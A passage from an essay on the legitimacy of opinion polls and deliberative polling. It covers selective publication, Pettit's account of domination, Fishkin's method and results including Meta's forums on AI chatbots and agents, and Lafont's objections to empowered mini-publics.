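Selective publication can produce an apparent majority from chance alone. Suppose the public is evenly divided and a sponsor commissions 20 polls of 1,000 people each. Each poll has a 2.5% chance of overstating support by more than the 3.1-point margin of error, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. The sponsor could publish that poll as a 53% majority and report the usual margin of error. Testing different wordings would be cheaper and probably more effective, given the 40-point gap between responses to "welfare"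 and "assistance to the poor".

Polls also lose detail before they reach the public. According to The New Atlantis, pollsters usually turn opinions into quantified reports for sponsors, while media audiences get a summary. Bourdieu imagines readers learning that 50% of the French favor closing the railroads, but not that 40% object and 10% have no opinion.

In *The Perils of Polling*, Ginsberg writes that politicians, advocacy groups, the media and public officials sponsor thousands of surveys a year. People without money rarely commission one. Newport and colleagues warn that one side of an issue may have far more to spend on research than the other, so the poorer side may have little polling done on its behalf.

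Bourdieu thought the most important function of polls was to create the illusion of a single public opinion that justifies a policy. He remarked that the politician who used to say God was on his side now says "Public Opinion is on our side." Andrew Kohut, a pollster at the Pew Research Center, made a similar observation without the hostility, writing that leaders who can point to poll results have an easier time than leaders who cannot.

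The illusion may be weaker than Bourdieu supposed. Newport and colleagues note that leaders are wary of seeming to rely on polls, and that President George W. Bush and Vice President Dick Cheney made clear that they made decisions without consulting polls. The public is suspicious too. Schlozman (2003), in *Vox Populi*, reports an American survey from early 2001 in which 58% strongly agreed that officials consult polls mainly to stay popular and win reelection, while only 23% strongly agreed that officials do so because they believe the public should have a say. Still, a politician risks little by citing polls only when they support him.

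### Sanction, contestation and removal

Even if the people who make all these choices make them honestly, that would not be enough for Pettit. His theory of legitimacy starts from the idea that a person is unfree if she lives under somebody else's will, even a kindly one. He describes someone who wants to stop taking expensive weekend trips on impulse, so she gives a friend her passport and tells him to return it only at a week's notice. When the friend refuses to hand it over one Friday, he interferes with her but does not dominate her, because he is acting on her terms.

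A citizen can't set her own terms for the state, because others have the same interest in constraining it. Pettit proposes that citizens share equally in controlling the state, through a system of influence that is open to everyone and imposes constraints that everyone can accept. He imagines a ruling committee that settles the options, the method of decision and the decision itself. Even if the committee acted only on considerations that everyone recognized as relevant, it would still dominate the people, because nothing would force it to do so. A company that commissioned fair polls and followed them faithfully would be in the same position.

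Pettit's remedies include competitive elections, limits on the influence of wealth, independent auditors, and opportunities to challenge decisions in the courts, in the media and on the streets. These can force officials to defend a decision in public, accept a penalty for it or lose their jobs. In *Democratic control*, Pettit (2013) also requires that people's influence be "unconditioned", meaning independent of the goodwill of those in power. Poll respondents' influence depends on the sponsor's goodwill, because the sponsor chooses whether to ask them and whether to listen.

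If the developer later cites its 62% to justify refusing a much wider range of requests, a respondent who meant nothing of the kind may never find out. If she does, she can complain, but the company need not reply. Even if the firm agreed to delete her answer, the result would only change from 620 out of 1,000 to 619 out of 999, which still rounds to 62%. She also can't organize the other respondents, because the firm rightly keeps their names confidential. A single voter can't take back her ballot either, but voters together can use the next election to remove a government that claimed a mandate they never gave it.

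Pettit thinks that people who oppose a legitimate state's laws should do so within the system, for example at the ballot box, in court or through civil disobedience. This is a weaker duty than obedience, but it assumes a system in which they can object. If the refusal rests only on a poll, a user who disagrees with it has no such system. She may be able to switch to another product, and Pettit allows that people who could freely leave for an acceptable alternative would not be dominated. But in that case her freedom to leave protects her, and the poll adds nothing to that protection.

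### Polls between elections

Pollsters can reply that officials face voters only every few years, and that polls let the public express displeasure sooner. Newport and colleagues argue that polls could give all Americans a say "above and beyond the periodic vote", whether or not they donate to campaigns or have access to politicians. They see this as a counterweight to wealthy interest groups. They also want leaders who act against public opinion to explain why, which is harder to avoid when the poll results are public.

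The evidence partly supports them. Newport and colleagues review a large body of research and find a substantial connection between American public opinion and government policy. They add that nobody fully understands how much of this connection comes from leaders deliberately using information about public opinion. Some of it might exist without polls, since politicians also hear from constituents and worry about reelection.

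Polls help hold officials to account when someone can punish them. If 70% of voters oppose a minister's plan, the minister knows that rival candidates can campaign against it. The threat comes from the next election. A company faces no election, so an unfavorable poll can hurt it only if customers, investors or legislators respond.

Rivals can also contest a poll by commissioning their own, if they can afford it. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) runs a Transparency Initiative to make the methods behind individual polls public. Newport and colleagues, writing as an AAPOR task force, suggested going further, with a clearinghouse that would gather the polls on each topic and review their results. That would make it harder to cite one convenient result and ignore the others, but it would not help with results that sponsors never released or questions that nobody paid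 to ask.

### Polls and town halls

Many people would prefer to be heard through channels other than the polls meant to give them a voice. Silber, Holbrook and Johnson (2023), in *The Role of Public Opinion Research in the Democratic Process*, used several American surveys to compare the views of the public, journalists and politicians. They describe a paradox in which members of the public believe they can influence policy but consider polls less useful for this than less representative channels, such as town hall meetings. Journalists and politicians are more likely to think polls are the best way for the public to inform policymakers.

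In the 2001 survey that Schlozman describes, 43% of the public chose town hall meetings as the best way for officials to learn what the majority thinks, and 25% chose polls. The appendix to *The Role of Public Opinion Research in the Democratic Process* shows that Democratic politicians preferred polls to town meetings by 55% to 26%, while Republican politicians preferred town meetings by 45% to 41%. The sample included only about 70 Republicans, so their narrow preference could easily be due to chance.

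A town hall is a worse way to learn what the majority thinks than a good poll, because the people who turn up are not typical. But anyone there can raise a subject that was not on the agenda and ask a follow-up question if the official dodges the first. This may be what people find missing from polls. In the 2001 survey, 80% agreed that poll questions don't give people the opportunity to say what they really think.

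Journalists and politicians agreed with this complaint even more strongly than the public, averaging 3.41 and 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 3.29. They had these doubts about the questions even though they were more confident than the public that polling rests on sound scientific practices, averaging 3.26 and 3.09 against 2.52. In a 2017 survey, 36% of Americans said they trusted polls a great deal or a good amount, and 61% said not very much or not at all. All these figures come from polls, and the people who distrust polls most may have refused to take part.

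### Losers' consent

The people who opposed a decision also have to be willing to accept it as legitimate, which political scientists call "losers' consent". Pettit offers a test of whether they have good reason to accept it. If a zoning decision lowers the value of a woman's house, she should be able to see it as tough luck, like a natural accident, rather than resent it as somebody imposing their will on her. People may still accept a decision that fails this test or reject one that passes.

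In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) studied what makes people accept losing a vote. They recruited 181 people online in the United States and had them vote on three workplace proposals, including a $30 minimum wage. They then told every participant that each decision had gone against them. Before hearing this, about half the participants explored a display showing where others probably stood on each proposal, with recordings of people describing their lives and experiences. About half had also given a 45-minute interview to an AI interviewer a week or so earlier.

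Among people who had not been interviewed, the display raised trust in the decisions by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of them by 0.77. It also seemed to raise willingness to abide by the decisions by 0.34, though the evidence was weaker. Support for the proposals hardly changed. The interview, the part of the process most like a survey, made people feel more heard but did not clearly increase their trust. Among people who had been interviewed, the display raised trust by only about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these participants may have felt more invested in the process and so reacted more negatively when they lost.

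The 38% might therefore accept the developer's refusal more readily if it let people hear the majority's reasons and experiences. But people can come to accept a decision without gaining a better reason to. The researchers wanted every participant to lose, so they selected the profiles in the display to show a crowd that mostly disagreed with the participant. Supporters of the $30 minimum wage saw a crowd that opposed it, and opponents saw one that favored it. The display therefore increased people's trust in majorities that the researchers had arranged. One participant who had not seen the display correctly called the process "rigged".

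## How deliberative polling works and what it changes

In the late 1980s, the political scientist James Fishkin began developing a poll that would give respondents more than an ordinary interview does, including arguments from people who disagree with them. In a deliberative poll, researchers question a random sample, give its members balanced information, bring them together to discuss the issue, and then question them again. Fishkin ran the first one in the United Kingdom in 1994, according to Colorado Politics (2026).

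A deliberative poll is one kind of mini-public, a small group of citizens, usually chosen at random, who learn about an issue and discuss it. The last questionnaire records their considered judgments, the opinions they hold after learning about the issue, discussing it and reflecting on it. Fishkin wants to estimate what the public would think if everyone had the time and means to consider the question properly. No election will test that estimate, because the whole public never deliberates in this way. The estimate's value depends on how well the organizers carry out each step.

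### The procedure

In September 2019, Fishkin and his colleagues gathered 526 registered American voters at a hotel in Dallas for a deliberative poll called America in One Room. All but three stayed to the end. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) explain what they did and why in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*

The organizers began with a random sample of voters, which NORC recruited from its probability-based panel, to avoid relying on the people who attend town halls because they already care. Fishkin also thinks a small gathering gives people a reason to pay attention, because what a person says can matter in a room of 13. It is otherwise rational for most citizens to remain ignorant about policy, since one opinion among millions will almost never make a difference.

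Before seeing any materials, the participants rated 47 policy proposals in a questionnaire, from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor). The organizers kept these answers, which on their own would have been an ordinary poll, as a baseline.

The briefing materials came next and set out the best evidence for and against each proposal. Experts with opposing views and a nonpartisan advisory committee checked them for balance and accuracy. The materials are meant to address both ignorance and one-sided knowledge. Fishkin and colleagues suspect that many partisans have never seriously considered the other party's arguments, because their friends and news sources do not present them.

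The organizers then assigned people at random to small groups, which kept the same members all weekend. Participants had to give their own reasons and listen to other people's, which they would not hear in an ordinary interview. Trained moderators took each group through the arguments on both sides without hinting at their own opinions.

The groups also agreed on questions to put to panels of competing experts in plenary sessions, and could send queries to neutral fact checkers. Participants could therefore ask about something the briefing had left out, whereas survey respondents have to work with the information in the questionnaire.

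On the last day, everyone filled in the first questionnaire again, in confidence. Fishkin's participants do not vote or raise their hands, so nobody has to reveal a final opinion to the group. This is meant to protect them from pressure to go along with the rest, whether or not they change their minds. Citizens' juries, another type of mini-public, usually try to agree on a recommendation.

Fishkin and colleagues report that when researchers have tested the parts of the process separately, people who received only information changed their opinions little or not at all. Mailing everyone the briefing would be much cheaper, but it probably wouldn't have the same effect as the full process.

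Another 844 voters from the same panel answered essentially the same questions at about the same times without reading the briefing or attending the event. The organizers needed this control group to tell how much opinion would have changed anyway.

### Estimating the effect

Let P₁ and P₂ be the participants' average ratings of a proposal before and after the event, and C₁ and C₂ the controls' average ratings at about the same times. The estimated effect of deliberation is

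(P₂ − P₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

A forum on AI chatbots that Meta organized with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab in October 2023 shows why the subtraction matters. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports how German participants rated the proposal that chatbots should be as humanlike as possible, even if the user is not informed. Their average rating fell from 2.76 to 2.07, a drop of 0.69 that chance would produce less than once in a thousand times. But the control group's average also fell, from 3.53 to 3.02, a drop of 0.50. The estimated effect of the forum is therefore −0.69 + 0.50 = −0.19, and nearly three-quarters of the apparent change had nothing to do with the event.

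Even the remaining 0.19 may be chance. If individual changes have a standard deviation of s points among both the participants and the controls, the standard error of the effect is

√(s²/n_P + s²/n_C)

where n_P and n_C are the numbers of participants and controls. There were 399 German participants and 236 controls. With s = 3, which is roughly consistent with the report's significance tests, the standard error is √(9/399 + 9/236) = 0.25. The 95% interval runs from about −0.67 to 0.29, so deliberation may have made Germans more hostile to secretly humanlike chatbots, slightly less hostile, or neither.

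The calculation assumes that participants and controls would have changed by the same amount without the event. This is more plausible if the two groups start out alike. They were nearly alike in Brazil, Spain and the United States, but the German groups differed significantly on 13 of 36 proposals, including this one, before deliberating.

One example of the problem is the largest German effect, which concerned whether chatbots should take their information primarily from organizations in the user's own country. The estimated effect was 1.01 points, but more than half of it came from the controls, whose average fell by 0.53 while the participants' rose by about 0.48. The participants had started 0.70 below the controls. If part of that gap was due to chance, the two groups would have moved closer together even without the event.

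### Results in Texas and Dallas

In the best-known early deliberative polls, eight Texas utilities consulted customers between 1996 and 1998 about where their future power should come from. Averaged across the eight utilities, the share of participants who said they would pay more each month for renewable energy rose from a little over half to more than 80%, though their answers did not commit them to paying. The utilities went on to invest in wind power, and in 1999 the Texas legislature required more renewable generation, although the polls were only one influence on these decisions.

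America in One Room dealt with more divisive subjects. Fishkin and colleagues classified 26 of the 47 proposals as extremely polarized, meaning that most Democrats and most Republicans who took a position were on opposite sides, and at least 15% of each party chose the most extreme rating on its side. The table gives the average ratings for some of these proposals before and after the weekend.

| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans |
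|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of refugees resettled in the US | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 |
| Keep protections for people brought to the US illegally as children | 8.74 → 9.25 | 4.64 → 6.11 |
| Issue more visas for low-skilled workers where industries need them | 7.28 → 8.17 | 4.52 → 6.38 |
| Commit to the Paris climate agreement | 8.9 → 9.06 | 3.7 → 4.54 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.94 | 3.5 → 2.96 |

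Over the weekend, the parties drew significantly closer on 20 of the 26 proposals. Republican support for taking fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%. Democrats, who already opposed the idea, opposed it more strongly afterward, but Republicans moved further in the same direction, so the gap narrowed. The gap on the Green New Deal widened slightly, though by no more than chance could explain.

These results held up much better against controls than the German chatbot result did. The controls hardly changed their views, and nearly all the participants' shifts on immigration remained significant when compared with the controls' shifts.

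The comparison matters even more for people who began at the extremes. Republicans who had given the refugee proposal a 10 gave it 6.49 on average after the weekend. Anyone who starts at 10 can only stay there or go down, so if some people answer partly at random, as Converse thought many do, the group's average would fall in a second interview even if no one had deliberated.

The changes also didn't all favor one party. On average across the polarized proposals in each area, participants moved left on immigration, health care, the environment and foreign policy, but right on the economy, where Democrats became less supportive of the most ambitious plans for redistribution.

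### Whether the changes last

The researchers questioned participants and controls again in July 2020, ten months after the event. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) combines each person's answers on the 26 polarized proposals into a single score from liberal to conservative. Participants had moved a good part of the way back toward their original positions, and the remaining change seemed to vanish when the researchers compared it with the change among controls.

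Fishkin and colleagues don't think this undermines a deliberative poll as a consultation. The organizers wanted to know what people think while the arguments are fresh, and they expected memories to fade once participants went home to their usual news and friends. This is a fair defense if people simply forgot what they had heard, but the surveys don't show whether they did. If some of them instead met better arguments in the following months, the defense is weaker, because there is more reason to treat their later opinion as their considered judgment.

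The weekend may have had a more lasting effect on how people voted. In October 2020, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 3.8 percentage points among controls and by 28.2 among participants. Since this compares the two groups only after the event, some of the gap could reflect earlier differences between them. To allow for that, the researchers built a model that predicted controls' votes from their characteristics and opinions in 2019, and applied it to the participants. It worked well for most of them, but participants with moderate to somewhat liberal policy views were more likely to support Biden than it predicted.

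Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to a "civic awakening". Participants followed the campaign more closely than controls did and were more likely to think their political opinions were worth listening to. After ten months, more of them also knew which party controlled each house of Congress, though they had not learned this over the weekend.

The awakening in Dallas also made participants less like the voters they were supposed to represent, most of whom would never have such a weekend. Their views afterward were therefore a less reliable guide to what the rest of the public thought.

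### Deliberative polls about AI

Meta's 2023 forum was a forerunner of several deliberative polls on AI. It had 1,545 participants and a control group of 1,108 in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The participants met by video on a Stanford platform, where software moderated the discussions instead of people.

Participants in three of the four countries became significantly less favorable to letting chatbots use people's past conversations without telling them. Compared with controls, their average rating fell by 1.15 points in Brazil, 0.60 in the United States and 0.49 in Spain. In the same three countries, participants became more favorable than controls to using past conversations if the user knows about it and can delete them. Deliberation seems to have worked as it should here, since participants distinguished between two versions of a practice they might first have judged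 as a whole.

Across the four countries, 30 of 144 comparisons with controls were significant at the 5% level, when chance would have produced about seven. The evidence is weaker for the United States, where four of 36 were significant and chance would have produced about two. On most questions, a weekend of discussion didn't measurably change the American average. Chang and colleagues rightly say that such results are still informative, because participants kept their opinions after hearing opposing arguments. A company relying on an ordinary poll would have got much the same answer on those questions.

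Meta's next forum, on AI agents, drew nearly 900 people from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025).

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 deliberative poll on the proposals in Colorado's AI law, which concerned algorithms that help make decisions about people in areas such as employment, health care and housing. The poll had 202 participants and 273 controls from across the United States, and 52 participants and 67 controls from Colorado.

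These samples are small for estimating effects. If individual changes again have a standard deviation of 3 points, the margin of error for the national effect is about 0.55 points on a scale from 0 to 10. For Colorado it is about 1.1 points, which is larger than all but one of the 144 effects in Meta's forum. The poll would probably have missed any effect of deliberation on Coloradans, whose law was at issue, unless that effect was unusually large.

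A month later, 503 people in the United States and India took part in a forum on AI agents, which are systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal also took part. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026), participants supported using agents for repetitive or low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. They were more open to risky uses if the agent protected their privacy and had to get their final approval. They also wanted agents to adapt to their culture by asking them about it, instead of inferring it from their location or language.

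The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) published more detailed figures for Meta's forum on AI wearables, which 319 Americans attended the same month. Before deliberating, 72.5% wanted AI glasses to capture only what the wearer tells them to, and afterward 85.5% did. Opposition to glasses that select what to capture on their own rose from 54.7% to 72.7%. The lab checked that participants resembled a control group beforehand but reported changes only for participants, so some of these shifts might have happened without the forum.

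The majority view stayed the same on both questions and gained support. Opposition to glasses that decide for themselves rose by 18 points, while the share with no opinion fell by 9.4, the share in the middle by 6.4, and the share in favor by 2.2. On this question, the forum seems to have helped undecided people make up their minds more than it changed the minds of those who had already decided.

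Considered judgments can also be hard to combine into a policy. After deliberating, 68% of participants agreed that people should decide for themselves how to use AI glasses in public, guided by social norms, and 65% opposed having no rules for such use. Only 39% wanted governments to decide, and 24% wanted companies to. Someone could hold all these views consistently by treating social norms as the rules. But a company couldn't determine from these results whether to put a recording light on the glasses.

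Participants learned some things much better than others. The share who could identify an accurate description of "frontier AI" rose from 51% to 79%, and the share who knew what it means for a language model to hallucinate rose from 38% to 55%. But only 13% could say what kind of data such models use, compared with 12% before, and fewer than half knew how AI models learn. People don't need to know this to judge whether they want strangers filming them, but they would need to know more to judge whether a company can reliably stop its model from revealing what the glasses recorded.

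### Who attends, who briefs and who speaks

More people turn down a deliberative poll than a telephone poll, because it takes a weekend rather than a few minutes. For the 2023 forum, YouGov interviewed 4,082 Americans from an opt-in panel, of whom 1,357 were interested in taking part. It invited 968 of them, and 393 took part and completed the final survey, just under 10% of those interviewed.

YouGov chose the controls from among interested people too, which makes the comparison between the groups fairer but doesn't make either group more typical of the country. Chang and colleagues go too far in calling the weighted results generalizable to each country's population, because weighting can't show what people unwilling to spend a weekend discussing chatbots would have thought if they had taken part. A night cleaner who works weekends may also be unable to attend, and so loses much of the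 advantage that Verba saw in surveys.

The people who prepare the briefing have more influence than those who word an ordinary questionnaire, because participants spend days with the briefing. When a dispute has two organized sides, as most of those in Dallas did, opponents on an advisory committee can catch a slanted argument. They may be less help on a new subject, where nobody yet knows which objections matter. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that the reviewers for the forum on agents included the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Collective Intelligence Project. But reviewers comment on the proposals they are given, and somebody else has usually chosen the subject.

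The lab compared ten national samples from Meta's forums from 2023 to 2025. In all ten, the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose after deliberation, by 1.1 to 11.8 percentage points. Participants may have learned that AI was more useful than they had supposed. In 2023, they were also more likely to have used a chatbot by the end than at the start, and some may have liked it. A briefing that favored AI could have had the same effect. An independent group could test that by giving part of the sample a briefing written by AI's critics.

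Participants seldom complain of bias. In Dallas, more than 90% strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. At the wearables forum, 20% agreed that the discussion platform had sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions, although 87% found the event valuable overall. Participants may also fail to notice effective influence.

Men, white people and people of higher social class often do most of the talking in group discussions. Stanford's platform limits each turn to 45 seconds and prompts quiet members to speak, according to democracy.community. This evens out speaking time, but members may still defer to the most educated person in the group.

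*Deliberative Distortions?*, by Luskin, Sood and colleagues, examines three ways discussion could distort opinion. Group members' opinions might become more alike, the group might move toward the extreme it already leaned toward, or its average opinion might move toward that of its socially advantaged members. In the deliberative polls studied, none of these effects was routine or strong. Fishkin co-wrote the paper. The finding applies to groups with trained moderators and balanced materials, not to discussion in general.

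*Beyond Polarization* (2026) offers more direct evidence that reasons matter. When people voiced support for a proposal during discussion, their group's opinion tended to shift toward it, and the link was stronger when they justified their support well. It was no stronger when their argument was new to the discussion. This is encouraging, but the evidence is correlational, and people may have given better justifications for positions their group was already inclined to accept.

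Participants may also have too little time to discuss many reasons. The Dallas event covered 47 proposals, about nine per issue area. If each area had a single 90-minute group discussion, a group of 13 had less than ten minutes per proposal, or about 45 seconds per person. Participants also had meals and plenary sessions together, but this is still a modest amount of argument compared with years of partisan news.

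### Fishkin's trilemma

Fishkin describes a trilemma among three democratic values: political equality, deliberation and mass participation. He argues that efforts to achieve any two tend to undermine the third. A referendum with high turnout combines equality with mass participation, but most voters have little reason to study the question. Inviting everyone to public discussions might combine participation with deliberation, but educated and confident people would attend more often and say more. A deliberative poll combines equality with deliberation by limiting participation to a small sample of citizens.

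A country with enough money might escape the trilemma. In 2004, Bruce Ackerman and Fishkin proposed a "Deliberation Day", on which the whole country would meet in small groups a few weeks before a national election. A country like the United States, with 260 million adults, would need 20 million moderators for groups of 13. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* therefore investigates whether an automated moderator can produce some of the effects of face-to-face deliberative polls. Cheap moderation would remove one obstacle, but people could still stay home, and those who did would probably not be a random selection.

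Deliberative polling helps public reasoning more than it helps the other three components of democratic authority. Suppose the developer replaced its 1,000 interviews with a deliberative poll of 500 people. Participants would hear why a refusal might prevent harm and why it might be pointless, and some would change their minds. But the pharmacist who needs the answers at work might still not be heard. Roughly one American adult in 800 is a pharmacist, so a sample of 500 would have about an even chance of including none, and a group of 13 would have less than a 2% chance of including one. Participants would learn of his problem only if it was in the briefing or an expert mentioned it. The public would also learn the majority's reasons only if somebody published them, and readers could not respond before the final questionnaire.

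Deliberative polling improves equal standing only among participants, who get similar chances to speak and each fill in one questionnaire. Almost everyone else still has no say, as with any other random sample. People who can't spare a weekend to take part are worse off than in an ordinary poll.

Deliberative polling, like ordinary polling, does not itself authorize participants to make decisions. At the end, they still report their opinions on a confidential questionnaire. They know more than ordinary respondents about how the organizers will use their answers, but knowing that a company will read a recommendation does not give them the power to decide. Whether a public body could give a deliberating sample that power is a separate question.

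Deliberative polling makes polling slightly more accountable. In Dallas, the organizers took most of the topics from an earlier survey of what the public wanted the presidential candidates to discuss, so the public had some influence on the agenda. Participants could question experts, and an advisory committee could object to the briefing. But participants could not add a proposal to the final questionnaire, and the method gives them no way to make a sponsor or a legislature act on the results.

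The future of Colorado's AI law was already uncertain when the lab's participants discussed it. The law was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators postponed it to the end of June after they failed to agree on changes in a special session. A work group that included industry representatives and consumer advocates followed, and Colorado has since replaced the law, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). Taking part in the deliberative poll did not give anyone a vote on the replacement or a right to an explanation of it.

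## Whether a deliberating sample can decide for everyone else

A legislature could pass a law giving the members of a deliberative poll the power to decide. For example, it could invite 500 randomly chosen citizens to deliberate about a disputed question and promise beforehand that whatever most of them favored at the end would take effect. The members would know they were making the decision, and an elected body would have given them the right to make it. That would meet much of the objection that survey answers authorize nothing.

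There is also a practical reason to skip a further vote. If the proposal has to pass a referendum, most voters will not have heard the arguments that persuaded the sample's members. They may vote on the opinions they already had, in which case the deliberation will have made no difference. Lafont sets out this reasoning fairly but opposes what she calls empowered mini-publics, whose decisions bind everybody without further approval.

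### The filter and the mirror

Mini-publics attract deliberative democrats because they seem to combine a filter with a mirror. Deliberation filters raw opinions into considered judgments, and random selection makes the group a mirror of the population. A panel of specialists offers only the filter, and an ordinary poll offers only the mirror. Lafont argues that a mini-public can't claim power on the strength of both:

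1. If a mini-public deserves power because its members judge well after deliberating, power should go to whoever judges best.
2. There is no reason to expect that a cross-section of citizens will always judge best.
3. If it deserves power because its members resemble the people, they must still resemble them when they decide.
4. Deliberation changes members' opinions, so by the time they decide, they no longer think as the people do.
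5. So neither the filter nor the mirror justifies giving power to a mini-public.

To support the second premise, Lafont points out that specialists know more about a complex subject than laypeople with a few days' training. Organizers who cared only about good decisions might also add foreigners with useful experience, or exclude citizens likely to be biased, as courts do when selecting juries. And if the public's unfiltered opinion deserves no special consideration, it is hard to see why governments should hold elections.

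The political theorist Hélène Landemore replies to the point about specialists by arguing that a varied group of ordinary people can solve problems better than a uniform group of experts, because its members see more sides of a problem. In *A militant defence of democracy* (2020), Lafont answers that this would make nearly everyone superfluous, because once a sample contained enough variety, the millions outside it would have nothing to add. She thinks people have a right to take part, however much or little they know, because the law will coerce them.

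The Dallas deliberative poll illustrates the fourth premise. Between Friday and Sunday, support for taking fewer refugees fell by almost half among the Republican participants, so their views went from being a fair guide to what Republicans in general thought to being a poor one. Lafont would call it usurpation if they had then claimed to speak for Republicans.

The weakness in the argument is that people can resemble each other in more than their opinions. A bus driver who changes her mind about refugees still has the same wages and commute, and her children still go to the same school. She may represent other bus drivers' interests better after a weekend of study. The filter and the mirror might also work together on a view like Estlund's, which combines procedural and instrumental requirements. A mini-public might know less than a panel of specialists and reflect current opinion less closely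 than a referendum, yet still be the best arrangement that nobody could reasonably reject. Lafont's argument about outvoted citizens suggests that some people could reasonably reject it.

### Losing to people one never chose

Suppose the 500 members vote 310 to 190 for a new law that a woman outside the group opposes. Supporters tell her to trust the members because they are people like her. Lafont partly agrees, since the members are ordinary citizens with no donors to please and probably tried to work out what would be best. But the woman can substitute their decision for her own only if they also share her values, and a representative sample of a divided country will include many people who don't.

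The 190 members on one side heard the same evidence as the 310 on the other and discussed it for just as long. A good sample will include supporters of both Planned Parenthood and the Pro-Life Action League, and nobody can trust both groups on abortion. If the members publish their reasons, someone outside the sample can find out which side she agrees with, but then she is relying on her own judgment rather than the sample's.

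Survey evidence fits this fairly well. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020), Lafont discusses research by James Pow, Lisa van Dijk and Sofie Marien, who found that people accepted a citizens' assembly's decision more readily when they saw its members as like themselves. But respondents also wanted the assembly to include people from the opposing camp and enough members who shared whatever trait mattered to the issue. They apparently didn't think just any fellow citizen could represent them.

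Lafont goes too far when she says that a nonparticipant has no more reason to think the majority shares her values than that the minority does. If the woman knew nothing about how her values bore on the question, she would have a 62% chance of agreeing with the majority after deliberating. Usually she knows more. The political theorist Robert Goodin suggests that she look at how many members who began with her opinion changed their minds. If 80% of them switched sides, she has some reason to think that she would have too. If only 10% did, she can infer little about herself from the overall result.

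Goodin's example is a deliberative poll held before Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic. Many participants at first opposed letting parliament choose the president, but came to prefer this to a direct election after considering who could afford a national campaign. An Australian who shared their original opinion could reasonably have reconsidered it on hearing this, but she would have been using the result as evidence, which she remained free to reject. In the referendum, Australians voted against the republic by 55% to 45%.

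### Blind deference

Lafont argues more broadly that empowered mini-publics require blind deference from citizens. After critics objected that everyone defers to someone, Lafont distinguished three possible meanings of "blind deference".

A person's deference is *politically* blind if she has no reason to expect the decision to match the one she would make given the relevant information and her own values and aims. A voter who tosses a coin to choose between candidates defers in this way. Deference is *reflectively* blind if she has no reason at all for deferring to this person or group, and *informationally* blind if she knows nothing about the issue. Lafont objects to politically blind deference. Ignorance alone is not a problem, because a woman who knows nothing about fishing quotas can still follow a party whose priorities she shares.

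Goodin thinks what matters is whether people use their own judgment in deciding when and to whom to defer. Passengers on a sinking ship obey the captain because they can see that somebody has to coordinate the escape. He imagines one citizen who accepts majority decisions because of a proof, published by Michael Taylor and Douglas Rae in 1969, that under certain conditions majority rule gives each person her way more often than any other rule. Another has read Estlund and accepts them because she thinks they are the most likely to be correct. He says neither defers blindly.

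Lafont agrees that the citizen who relies on the proof doesn't defer blindly, since that citizen has a reason to expect decisions that fit her values. But Lafont thinks the citizen who has read Estlund does defer blindly, because a correct decision could go against everything that citizen cares about. Goodin asks why this citizen can't make correctness one of her values and adopt the majority's verdicts as her own.

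Lafont answers that people's beliefs depend on one another. Suppose a majority approves editing the genes of human embryos. They might think it harmless, or think its benefits outweigh its risks, or accept utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best consequences overall. Each reason has different implications for other questions. Someone who knows only the verdict can obey it, but can't tell which of her other beliefs she must give up. This is a good argument against deferring to a tally of confidential questionnaires, but it has less force against a mini-public that publishes its reasons.

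Her concession about the proof may also weaken her argument more than she admits. If majorities average 62% and a citizen is no more likely than anyone else to be in the minority, they will get their way 62% of the time under majority rule. A large random sample will nearly always reach the same majority decision as the whole population would after the same deliberation. So the citizen can also expect a mini-public's decision to match, about 62% of the time, the view they would hold after deliberating. The charge of blind deference applies to people who expect to keep losing, like Saunders's permanent minorities, but they have the same complaint about referendums.

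Jane Mansbridge, another political theorist, argues that deference is not blind if citizens authorize a body to decide and can later take the power back. Lafont replies that people could hand all decisions to a dictator on those terms and would still not live in a democracy. Lafont is surely right that consent at the start isn't enough, but it matters how much power people hand over and how easily they can take it back. A citizen who lets an assembly settle one question about zoning has given up much less power than the dictator's subjects.

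Mark Warren and Michael MacKenzie suggest a more modest kind of deference, in which people without time to study a referendum question follow a mini-public's recommendation. Lafont worries that this would exaggerate support for a proposal. One that would have won with 65% of the vote might win with 80%, and its opponents would then find it much harder to reopen the question, even though the extra voters had no opinion about it. But Lafont accepts that voters already follow parties and newspapers, so her objection depends on voters having better reason to trust that those sources share their values than that a mini-public does.

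Defenders of empowered mini-publics also accuse Lafont of inconsistency, because she accepts that courts may strike down laws. Judges are less like the population than a random sample is, and their decisions bind everyone. She replies that anyone can challenge a law in court, and that those who lose get specific reasons, which they can use to argue for a different decision later. Goodin thinks this is little consolation to someone who has lost. It also seems that a mini-public could have these features if it had to publish its reasons and citizens could petition for a new hearing. The objection would then apply to mini-publics that deliver a verdict without these features, not to selection by lot itself.

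### Rule by lot

The philosopher Alexander Guerrero would abolish elections. Under his plan, which Kolodny describes in a review for Boston Review, 20 legislatures would replace the US Congress. Each would have 450 randomly selected members and be responsible for one subject, such as water quality. Members would serve for three years, with 150 new ones joining each legislature every year. They would choose among proposals from advocacy and citizens' groups, hear from experts and the people affected, deliberate, and vote. Those selected could decline, but those who accepted would earn at least $100,000 a year.

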